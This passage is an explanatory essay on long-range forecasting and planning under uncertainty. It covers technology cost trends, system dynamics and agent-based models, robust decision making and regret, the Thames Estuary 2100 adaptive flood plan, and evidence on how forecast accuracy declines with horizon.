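The alternative to extrapolating costs is often to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to generate forecasts from the data available at various past dates, then compared both these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

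The statistical models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research center CMCC, the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But the longest horizon was ten years, and both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had changed the energy sector in ways the earlier data did not reflect. They warn against concluding that models are better in general.

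Wind power shows that expert forecasts and trend extrapolation can fail together. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, surveyed wind experts in 2015. By 2020 it found that costs had fallen below the low figures that the experts had given a 10% chance. It estimated that the recent learning rate for onshore wind was two to four times the long-term average, so extrapolating the long-term trend would also have been too pessimistic.

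Experts may be more useful when asked to rate a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each project needs its own design. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how quickly its cost will fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the estimated ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. However, experts may find these three well-known technologies easier to rate because they already know how their costs developed.

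Baumgärtner and Farmer have since tested a more detailed approach on solar and wind costs in dozens of countries. They split the cost of electricity into parts and forecast each separately. For solar, the cost of panels and the other building costs, such as installation and permits, have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other building costs have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If this continues, the cost of wind power will level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour however cheap turbines become, which a single trend line through the total cost would not show.

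Their tests support short forecasts more than long ones. They fitted the model to five-year periods and used it to predict how far each country's non-equipment costs would later differ from the world average. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. But these differences fade within several years, so a country's high costs today are almost no help in forecasting how it will compare in twenty years. They did not retest the global part of the model, because the two series were too short, and relied instead on earlier tests across many technologies, some by Farmer himself.

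Their forecast for 2050 also shows why past regularity doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. If solar costs keep falling at the present rate, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by then. But if solar and wind capacity kept growing at its present pace, the two would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before that. Under Wright's law, slower growth makes costs fall more slowly, which raises the forecast to between $12 and $15. Popper's warning about the conditions behind a trend applies here, but forecasters can see one of those conditions ending and allow for it.

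The error bands don't cover uncertainty about which model to use. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that reasonable models with the same learning rate gave substantially different costs, depending on how much they assumed that experience with one region or design lowers costs for others. For a new technology with little data, the choice of model may matter more than the shocks in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

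### Written models and mental models

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, made a different case for forecasting. He created system dynamics, a method of simulating a company or a city as stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of houses, and a flow, such as construction, changes it. In a feedback loop, a change eventually affects its own cause.

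In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that people usually understand the parts of a social system but misjudge what the parts will do together. His evidence came first from companies with problems such as falling market share or unstable employment. His team asked staff what policies they followed and put the answers into a simulation. In many cases, those policies alone could produce the problem, and staff who blamed outside forces responded by pursuing the same policies harder.

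For example, suppose a shop sells 100 units a week, and deliveries take four weeks. Sales then rise permanently to 110. Each week the manager orders enough to replace that week's sales and make up any shortage in her stock. Deliveries stay at 100 for four weeks, so her stock falls 10 units short, then 20, 30 and 40. Each time, she orders all the missing units again, although earlier orders for them are on the way. By the tenth week she has 100 units more than she wants. She knew all the facts needed to predict this with a simple spreadsheet.

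Forrester thought that if a city improves one thing, such as housing, people move in until jobs become scarcer or streets more crowded, and the city ends up no more attractive than other places. He concluded that governments should simulate a policy before adopting it, as engineers test an aircraft design before building it for passengers.

Hayek thought calculation was easy but nobody could collect the facts, while Forrester thought people generally had the facts they needed but could not work out the consequences. The shop fits Forrester's view because everything relevant is in the manager's order book. A city over forty years fits it much less well, since its future depends on where people will choose to move and which industries will hire them.

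A computer can correctly calculate the consequences of assumptions that are false. Forrester accepted that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it, and he built his models from statements about how a system works rather than by fitting them to past data. His simulations of companies reproduced problems that everyone already knew about, which is weaker evidence for the models than forecasting new problems would be.

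A model can beat intuition and still do worse than a trend line. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the climate together, used to greatly overestimate the future cost of renewable energy, while forecasts from past trends did well. The newer simulations are much closer to the trend forecasts. However, a trend line can't help a planner choose between two policies.

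### Simulating the people in an economy

J. Doyne Farmer, who worked on the technology forecasts, also argues for agent-based models of the economy. Such a model represents many households, firms or banks, gives each a rule for making decisions, and computes what happens as they interact. Farmer thinks this is more realistic than assuming, as many standard models do, that people find the best plan and that markets settle into balance. Booms and crashes can then arise from ordinary behavior without the modeler adding them.

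Helbing and Balietti make a similar case in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010). Simulated agents can differ from one another, remember the past and learn, whereas many economic models use one typical household to represent all households. Helbing and Balietti cite traffic simulations of whole cities, and of the daily travel of Switzerland's 7.5 million inhabitants, as evidence that simulating individual agents works on a large scale.

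In May 2020, Farmer and several colleagues published a forecast of how the first Covid lockdown would affect the British economy. Their model simulated each industry as it lost workers, customers and supplies, and they forecast that output in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official figure was 22.1%. The model was simpler than one with separate firms and households, but it traced how a shortage in one industry would affect others.

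This impressive forecast was made before the official figures came out, but the quarter was already half over, and the lockdown had hit so hard that most other influences on output hardly mattered. The result is evidence that a causal model can trace a large, known shock through an economy for a few months, but it does not show that the same model could forecast the economy of 2060, when firms may be making different products from different supplies.

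Agent-based models offer a partial answer to Lucas. If the agents can change their expectations when policy changes, the modeler does not have to assume that an old relation between inflation and unemployment will hold, but she still has to assume that the agents' rules for learning and deciding will, and over several decades those may change too. Helbing and Balietti acknowledge several obstacles of this kind: there is only one human history to test a model on, the rules of social life change, and researchers are part of the society they study.

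Hopes for such models have sometimes far exceeded the evidence. In *FuturICT*, Helbing (2011) proposed a "Policy Wind Tunnel" in which politicians could try out decisions on a simulated world. Helbing also warned that strongly connected systems are hard to predict and that planning for their future may be impossible. Wind tunnels are useful to engineers because they have compared the results with many real flights, but nobody has a comparable record for forty-year social policies.

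### The forecast implied by a choice

Forrester also argued that people cannot avoid using models and can choose only which ones to use. Nobody has a real city or economy in their head, so every decision about one already relies on a simplified picture of it. On this view, a mayor who refuses to make a formal forecast still acts on an unstated one, which nobody else can examine.

Suppose a town can spend £10 million on a wall that would prevent £100 million of damage if a major flood came during the wall's lifetime. If money is all that matters, the wall is worth building when the chance of such a flood is above 10%. A council that decides against it is acting as if the chance were lower. Once someone points this out, an engineer who thinks the chance is 30% can object, and the council has to explain why it disagrees. If the council had said only that the future was unknowable, the engineer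 would have less to argue against, but the town would be just as exposed to flooding.

This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, but it proves less about forecasting than it may seem to. We can infer from the council's choice, at most, whether it is acting as if the risk is above or below 10%. Even that inference may be wrong, because a council might build the wall at a 5% risk if the town could never recover from the loss. The argument also gives no reason to think the stated probability will be accurate. If officials write down 7% and then treat it as a measurement, they may prepare less well than if they had admitted that they could not tell 3% from 30%.

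Different choices can also depend on different predictions. The council could build foundations strong enough for a higher wall and decide on the height later, after observing the river for longer. It would then not need to know the chance of a major flood over the wall's whole life, though it would still be assuming that there will be time to react and that the stronger foundations are worth the extra cost.

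## The case for plans that do not depend on a forecast

Some people accept much of what the sceptics say about forecasting but think planners can still choose a plan that works acceptably in many futures, or one they can change as they learn more, rather than the plan that would work best in the most likely future. For example, a council can build strong foundations for a wall and decide the wall's height later.

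### Reform in small steps

Karl Popper argued against historicism but still supported social reform by governments. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government tries a limited reform, compares the results with what it expected, and corrects its mistakes. He preferred this to redesigning a whole society from a blueprint, because when everything changes at once nobody can tell which change caused which result.

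The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought officials already worked in roughly this way and were right to. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that nobody has the time or knowledge to rank all of society's values, list every possible policy and work out all the consequences. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, pick one, and expect to revise it. Lindblom added that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted stronger federal welfare programs, while conservatives hoped it would reduce union demands for private pensions.

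Small steps work best when results come quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse. A city can try out a bus lane for six months, but it can't test a flood barrier by building a tenth of it. If the main effects of a policy take forty years to appear, officials who adjust it every year will have made about forty changes before they learn whether the first was a mistake.

### Testing a plan against many futures

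Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed a method that also works for large decisions. (This Popper is Steven, of the American research organization RAND, not Karl.) They designed it for deep uncertainty, which they define as when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. In London, for example, scientists might disagree about how ice sheets melt or the chance of a one-metre rise in sea level, and residents might disagree about how much extra flood risk a view of the river is worth.

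The method, now known as Robust Decision Making, begins with four lists: the actions planners could take, the uncertainties they can't control, how these might interact, and the measures of success that different people care about. The planners then propose a plan, and a computer simulates it in hundreds to millions of futures. Even ten uncertain quantities with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. The computer searches for futures in which the plan does badly compared with the alternatives, and the planners use the results to revise the plan and test it again.

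Lempert and colleagues applied this approach to the conflict between economic growth and the environment in the 21st century, using a system dynamics model called Wonderland. They first tested fixed policies, from staying the course to a crash effort, and found that none did well across the whole range of futures. A crash effort wastes money if new technology would have cut pollution anyway, and staying the course does lasting damage if new technology doesn't cut pollution.

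They next tried setting environmental milestones and adjusting policy to reach them. The computer found futures in which this plan also performed poorly. The version they chose has ten-year milestones and yearly adjustments, but eases off if the cost rises too high. *Shaping the Future*, by the same team (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), calls this limit on costs a "safety valve". The plan did well in a wide range of futures under four measures of success.

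A group of RAND experts, standing in for people with a stake in the decision, then invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the team added these to the tests. The plan was still inadequate in a few futures. The last step of the method is to describe those futures, so that decision-makers know the risks they accept if they adopt the plan without further protection.

This approach needs no single state forecast, but it does need effect forecasts, because each simulation calculates what the plan would do in a given future. Suppose a new barrier would encourage people to build on the flood plain. If the model leaves that out, all 10 million simulations will overestimate the barrier's benefits. Lempert and colleagues say their models have to produce a full range of plausible futures, not a correct prediction. That standard is easier to meet, but a plan can still fail because of something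 missing from every simulation.

### Comparing plans by regret

Planners can compare plans without assigning probabilities by measuring regret, the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. The table shows the payoffs of three invented plans, with regret in brackets.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
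| Plan A | 100 (0) | 20 (35) | −10 (50) | 50 |
| Plan B | 60 (40) | 55 (0) | 40 (0) | 40 |
| Plan C | 30 (70) | 30 (25) | 30 (10) | 70 |

Plan B has the smallest maximum regret. Plan C gives the same result in every future, but B is better in all of them, so a predictable result alone does not make a plan good.

A planner who is confident in Future 1 should still choose A. If Future 1 has probability p and the other two futures are equally likely, the expected payoff of A is 100p + 5(1 − p) and that of B is 60p + 47.5(1 − p). A is better only if p is above 42.5/82.5, or about 52%. The threshold is about 47% if all the remaining probability goes to Future 2, and about 56% if it all goes to Future 3. Two planners who put the chance of Future 1 at 10% and 40% can therefore both choose B without settling their disagreement.

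However, when planners choose the smallest maximum regret, adding a plan they would never choose can change how they rank the others. Suppose someone proposes a Plan D that pays 130 in Future 1 and loses 50 in each of the others. D's maximum regret is 105, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible payoff in Future 1 to 130, which increases B's maximum regret to 70 while A's stays at 50. Planners using the rule would now prefer A to B, although neither plan has changed. This is a good reason to look at the whole table, as Robust Decision Making encourages planners to do, rather than only at the largest regret.

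### Adapting London's flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan uses a method called adaptive pathways. It sets out a sequence of possible steps and the conditions that would make each one necessary, and leaves some choices open. The Environment Agency has fixed how high the flood walls must eventually be, but it will change the deadlines if projections of sea level change. This makes sense because the date is much harder to forecast than the height. The University of Southampton gives an average rise of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, the sea would take about 139 years to rise by 50 centimetres, but at 10 millimetres a year it would take 50 years.

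| Step | Why it becomes necessary | Present deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise some downstream walls by about 30 to 60 cm | They will stop giving enough protection against storm tides | 2040 |
| Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm | They will no longer keep out regular high tides | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | The present barrier will stop giving enough protection against storm tides | 2070 |
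| Add locks and a second set of gates | Raising the upstream walls again would change the riverside too much | 2120 |

Every five years, the Environment Agency checks how many people, homes and businesses are in the estuary, the condition of the defences and how much wildlife habitat remains. It also tracks the rate of sea-level rise and the latest climate projections. Carbon Brief describes thresholds at rises of about 1 metre and 1.5 metres, each of which would require a new set of improvements.

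Another threshold is the number of times the barrier closes, which Brand and Haigh explain must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would allow the Agency to let more tides through. It also intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods. This is cheaper than building anything, but it will increase the flood risk in parts of west London until other measures are in place.

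In the first full review of the plan, published in 2023, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the choice of the next barrier from 2050 to 2040. It also allowed 10 to 15 years for planning the downstream work instead of 5, and cut its forecast of the estuary's tidal habitat loss by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598. The original dates were poor forecasts, but the Agency found this out while it still had time to act. A plan to start the upstream work on a fixed date in the 2060s would have been harder to correct.

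Revising a plan does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out. Julia Brown, who chaired the plan's advisory group, noted in an Environment Agency press release that the Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences. Many other owners will have to pay for work or allow it on their land when a deadline approaches. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people inside the Agency doubt that so many landowners can be brought into the upstream work.

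### Do the chosen futures hide a forecast?

Critics can argue that robust planning hides probabilities instead of avoiding them. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth future to the original table, in which A yields 100, B 40 and C 30. B's maximum regret rises to 60, so A, whose maximum regret is 50, becomes the recommended plan. The analyst has changed the recommendation without stating any probability, by treating the new future as plausible enough to include.

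A plan that succeeds in 90% of simulated futures does not necessarily have a 90% chance of success, even if there are millions of simulations, because the percentage depends on which futures the analyst includes. An analyst who simulates growth rates between 0% and 6% will include many more booms than one who stops at 3%, so a plan that works best in a boom will appear more reliable.

Defenders can reply that the list of futures is at least open to inspection, and anyone who thinks one is missing can add it and rerun the tests. After the tests, they can also calculate how likely the bad futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice. If that threshold is 52%, people only have to judge whether the probability is above or below it, which is usually easier than estimating it exactly. This works well when the threshold is far from most people's estimates. If those estimates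 range from 45 to 60%, people still need a better forecast.

### When waiting is dangerous

An adaptive plan only works if the warning comes early enough. London's present barrier was a response to the flood of 1953, but even after that disaster it took about 30 years to open. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the barrier officially opened in 1984.

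Suppose a barrier becomes inadequate once the sea has risen by 1 metre, and its replacement takes 30 years to build. If the sea is rising by 10 millimetres a year, it will rise another 30 centimetres during construction, so work must start when the rise reaches 70 centimetres. At 20 millimetres a year, work must start at 40 centimetres. In general,

starting level = danger level − rate of rise × construction time

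The planners don't need to know the sea level in 2100, but they need a forecast of how fast it will rise over the next 30 years and how long construction will take. Companies that promise new safeguards once an AI system reaches a stated level of ability also need a forecast if the safeguards take longer to develop than the system does.

London may already have too little time to replace the Thames Barrier. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. The Greenwich Wire's summary adds that a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. If it took that long, a decision in 2040 would leave no allowance for delay before 2070. A barrier needed by 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have required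 a decision by 2020. The Agency has said publicly that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier, but its published plan still assumes 2070.

Supporters of robust planning can answer that adapting doesn't have to mean waiting. If the simulations include a future in which the barrier fails early, a plan that delays construction will do terribly there, and the planners will see a reason to start sooner. But this depends on someone including that future. Planners also have to decide which catastrophes to take seriously, because almost any plan looks bad in some imaginable one. To do that, they have to judge probability at least roughly, especially when the harm would be sudden or permanent and they could not correct the plan afterwards.

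### The price of flexibility

Keeping options open also costs money. Suppose stronger foundations would add £1 million to the cost of the council's wall. Raising the wall later would cost £3 million with the stronger foundations and £8 million without them. They would save £5 million if the wall had to be raised, so they are worth buying if the chance of that is above 20%. If the need would arise only in 30 years, and the council discounts future money at 3.5% a year, the saving is worth about £1.8 million today and the chance would have to be above 56%.

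In London, the Environment Agency wants to secure rights to land for every barrier option until it chooses one. Land in the estuary is in very high demand, and some of what the agency secures will turn out to be unnecessary. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan at about £16.2 billion for 2023 to 2100, about 50% more than in 2012. The causes of that increase include inflation and defences that are wearing out faster than expected, so it doesn't show how much flexibility costs.

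Flexibility is a form of insurance, and planners can include its cost in their simulations, so that an option that is expensive to keep open and rarely useful does badly. This answers the complaint that robust planners ignore costs, but how much to pay for an option still depends on how likely planners are to use it, as with the council's foundations.

### Evidence from results

Few studies compare the outcomes of robust or adaptive plans with those of conventional ones. Lempert and colleagues showed that their plan did well in a model, and they made no policy recommendations based on it. They also cite two long-range policies that succeeded, the containment of the Soviet Union and the building of railways across North America, but both predate their method.

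Defenders can fairly point out that conventional planning lacks such evidence too. But a city that pays extra for flexibility would want to know how often it is worth the money. Researchers could get some idea from past decisions about reservoirs, power stations or sea walls. One team would use only the information available in, say, 1980 to choose the best plan for the most likely future, and another would use the same information to choose a robust plan. They would then estimate how each plan would have performed in the conditions that followed. The comparison would have to cover many decisions, because a robust plan is expected to do worse than a conventional one when the forecast is right.

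## How fast measured accuracy falls with time

How much a planner should spend on keeping her plans flexible depends partly on how quickly her forecasts lose accuracy. Researchers have measured this loss for several subjects, though mostly in forecasts that look less than five years ahead.

### What *Expert Political Judgment* did and did not find

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question was whether the largest party in a country's parliament would lose that position, keep it or strengthen it at the next election. People often summarize the result by saying the experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

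The chimpanzee represents a forecaster who gives every possible answer the same probability. If every question has three answers, each gets one third, and these forecasts account for none of the variation in outcomes. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation one to two years ahead and about 13% further ahead, usually at three to five years, according to the book's scores as given in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). The typical gap between the experts' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies barely widened, from about 15 percentage points to 16.

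In the book, people forecasting outside their own fields did about as well as specialists, and were slightly better calibrated on forecasts three to five years ahead. Specialists also had trouble doing better than predictions based on the past frequency of events when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

Tetlock may have encouraged a harsher reading in 2015, when he wrote in *Superforecasting* that experts' accuracy had declined "toward chance" five years out. The fall from 16% to 13% is only a small move toward chance. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero about 13 years ahead. But two points can't show whether the rate is constant, and the book had only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones to check this against. Tetlock and colleagues have since pointed out that the book contained no direct evidence on whether forecasting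 beyond five years is futile.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also put some longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The Moderate Meliorists rely on the resulting study of nuclear weapons and borders. Both groups estimated how likely each country was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with a verified test explosion to support the claim. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or about three minutes per country.

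The study classified people as experts mainly by how they described their own work. This gave four nuclear experts in 1988, and 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts in 1997. On nuclear questions, the experts' Brier scores averaged 0.034 over the three horizons, and the non-experts' averaged 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

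To judge these scores, we need to know how often the events happened. Each of the two groups answered questions about 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, and five of the 42 questions (12%) ended in a change within 25 years. Those five involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, once for each group, and India counts once. Of the 40 border questions, nine (23%) ended in a change.

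These frequencies cover only countries where change seemed possible. The researchers left out countries like Iceland because including every country would have made a forecast of "no change" almost impossible to beat. Three new nuclear powers would have been fewer than 2% of all countries.

The study used two baselines. One always predicts "no change". The other always states how often the events actually occurred, which is a demanding test because nobody could have known this in advance.

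| Subject and horizon | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

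The nuclear experts only tied with a "no change" forecast at five years, because almost nothing had changed yet. At 25 years, their error was less than half that of the "no change" forecast. Relative to a forecast that always gives the actual 25-year frequency, the Brier skill score is about 0.5 for the nuclear experts, 0.2 for the nuclear non-experts and 0.1 for both border groups.

Error grew by about 0.005 a year on borders, 2.5 times faster than the 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons. Some of this growth would have occurred even if the forecasters had known as much about the distant future as the near future, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and the Brier score of someone who knows only the frequency of an event gets worse as the event becomes less rare. Between five and 25 years, this actual-frequency baseline worsened by about 0.08 in both subjects. The border forecasters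 worsened by 0.09, so they lost a little of their lead over the baseline. The nuclear experts worsened by only 0.03 and pulled ahead of it.

Nuclear experts gave the countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years a 72% chance on average, compared with 52% from non-experts, and gave those that didn't 9%, compared with 13%. Their lead therefore did not come from giving every country a higher chance. When they put the chance above 50%, at any of the three horizons, the event did not happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

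### How far to trust the 25-year result

Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding makes little difference to the Brier score. A forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 4% can expect a score of 0.0384 if she can write 4%, and 0.04 if she has to write zero.

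Rounding a small probability to zero makes a large difference to the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened. If the event occurs, a forecast of 4% gets a penalty of 3.2, but a forecast of zero gets an infinite one. Tetlock and colleagues therefore treated every zero as 1%. The rounding also hid differences between forecasters, since a zero could stand for one chance in 25 or one in a million.

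A larger problem is that all the nuclear successes came from only three countries. When the study compares experts with non-experts, it counts each country at each horizon as a separate case, for a total of 126. But Pakistan's 1998 bomb test settled its question at all three horizons for the 1997 group, so the evidence is weaker than a sample of 126 suggests. Horizon and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in nuclear scores, so the country and the individual forecaster mattered much more.

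Tetlock and colleagues also checked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. In 2022 they consulted colleagues about which nuclear outcomes could plausibly have been reversed, and only Iran qualified. If Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then become nuclear powers too, it would have shrunk to 0.36.

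On borders, successful secessions by Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would have made everyone's scores slightly worse without separating the experts from the rest.

In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No nuclear war followed, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. We can't tell from one run of history whether the experts were right that the risk was low or were lucky.

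The study found skill in only one subject, nuclear weapons, and in a fairly calm period. That still refutes the strongest sceptical claim, that no political forecast can be better than guesswork after 25 years, but it is little guide to how many other subjects can be forecast that far ahead.

### Old predictions of technology

Researchers can get more long-range evidence without waiting by scoring predictions published decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts, but his 2019 review found that it was difficult to learn much from the old predictions.

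Many of the predictions are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a "reliable" forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 report forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years.

Few of the forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Their success rates also usually lack a baseline for comparison, so a high rate may only mean that the predictions were easy. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since the sponsors of even the most prominent exercises apparently never checked the results.

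Muehlhauser knew of several studies that had counted successes anyway. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that, of nine attributes, only a forecast's method and horizon had a statistically significant influence on its accuracy. They counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, which is three years for a ten-year forecast. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. The leeway grows with the horizon, so accuracy would probably have fallen even more steeply if the leeway had been fixed. Events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later.

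Open Philanthropy then paid one of the same researchers to examine more long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report based on a computer model of the world. Mullins's team could check 435 of the forecasts and used 423 in the statistical analysis. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten years ahead. Forecasts of the economy were the least accurate, and those based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion.

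The second result partly reflects the scoring rule. If forecasters typically miss the date by 20% of the horizon, they will be off by two years on a ten-year forecast and six years on a thirty-year forecast. The 30% rule counts both forecasts as correct, but the six-year error is worse for someone deciding when to open a factory.

Under the rule, the team also marked some good forecasts as failures. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the team marked the forecast wrong because employment had passed 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the rule. Another, from 1975, described the antennas that space agencies would be using in 1985. The team marked it wrong because the antennas were already in place by 1972. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

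Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from books (including one novel), reports and articles of the 1990s, and asked ten senior US Army scientists how far each had come true. They described overall accuracy as quite high, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons.

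Their test was easier to pass because a prediction could succeed if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even in experimental use, however early it had arrived. The assessors could also give partial credit. Kott and Perconti removed vague statements and turned "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, which made the list easier to score but less faithful to what the forecasters had written. Without a baseline, it is hard to know how much foresight the successes required, since an army officer in 1995 might also have done well by listing the projects in military laboratories.

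Other studies do find that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than other forecasts. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but Kott and Perconti put the share at about 80% for computers and communications. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. A plausible reason is that chips improved steadily, so forecasters could guess what computers would be able to do without knowing how engineers would achieve it.

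Kott and Perconti also cite a study of mental health care forecasts made in 1981. Forecasters said that nine developments would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and 13 of the 18 forecasts proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The result is mildly encouraging, but 18 forecasts are too few to show how accuracy changes with the horizon.

### Why distant questions can look easier

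Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems because users state probabilities and the sites keep all of them. Charles Dillon analyzed two such sites for Rethink Priorities, a research organization. He took about 47,500 forecasts from PredictionBook, where anyone could post a question. Forecasts made less than a year before the answer was known had an average Brier score of 0.162 (lower is better), compared with 0.140 for those made more than five years before.

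This is probably because people ask different questions about the distant future, not because they can see five years ahead more clearly than five months. Suppose a site posts questions on who will win a close election next month and whether a stable country will break up within ten years.

| Question | Early forecasts | Late forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Close election | 0.24, a month before | 0.16, a day before |
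| Break-up of a stable country | 0.06, ten years before | 0.01, a year before |

Forecasts on each question can improve as the date approaches even when, pooled across questions, those made a year or more ahead have much lower errors than those made within a month. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. In the real data, forecasts on the same question do generally improve as the date approaches.

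If a stated probability p is exactly right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 0 or 1. By a rough calculation from Dillon's figures, perfectly calibrated forecasters who gave the same probabilities as PredictionBook's users would have scored 0.138 on forecasts under a year and 0.118 on those over five years. The users' actual scores were worse by 0.024 and 0.022. Nearly all of the apparent improvement on longer-range forecasts therefore comes from users giving more extreme probabilities, as they should if those questions are easier.

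People also expected events to happen more often than they did, and this bias, which the average score does not show, grew with the horizon. Dillon fitted a simple correction to half of the data from the more active users. It would lower an 80% forecast to about 74% if the answer was less than a year away, and to about 58% if it was more than five years away. He warns against relying on the exact numbers. People may find it hard to give a low probability to a plausible story when it has years left to come true.

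On Metaculus, a site with stricter rules for settling questions, the community's combined forecast was slightly less accurate at longer horizons. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.151 within a year of the answer and between 0.167 and 0.169 further ahead. Few of the questions had been open for long, because the site started in 2015.

Accuracy fell much faster in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run for a US intelligence research agency. Most of its questions covered one to six months. Ordinary participants were almost always on the right side of 50% just before a question closed, but about 375 days before closing they were roughly as likely to be on the wrong side as the right one. They did no better than chance at one year, while some of the experts on nuclear weapons still had skill at 25 years. However, the tournament's organizers looked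 for questions with uncertain answers, while the nuclear questions included easy ones, such as whether Sweden would build a bomb.

### Recessions, growth and social attitudes

Economists forecast growth every year for many countries and later learn the results, so they should have had ample opportunity to improve. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines their record for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Those countries had 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell. The average private-sector forecast in April of the year before each recession predicted only five of them.

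A person who never predicted a recession would have done almost as well as the forecasters. Forecasters tended to lower their estimates before and during a recession, but they underestimated its size until the year was nearly over. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones and no more accurate.

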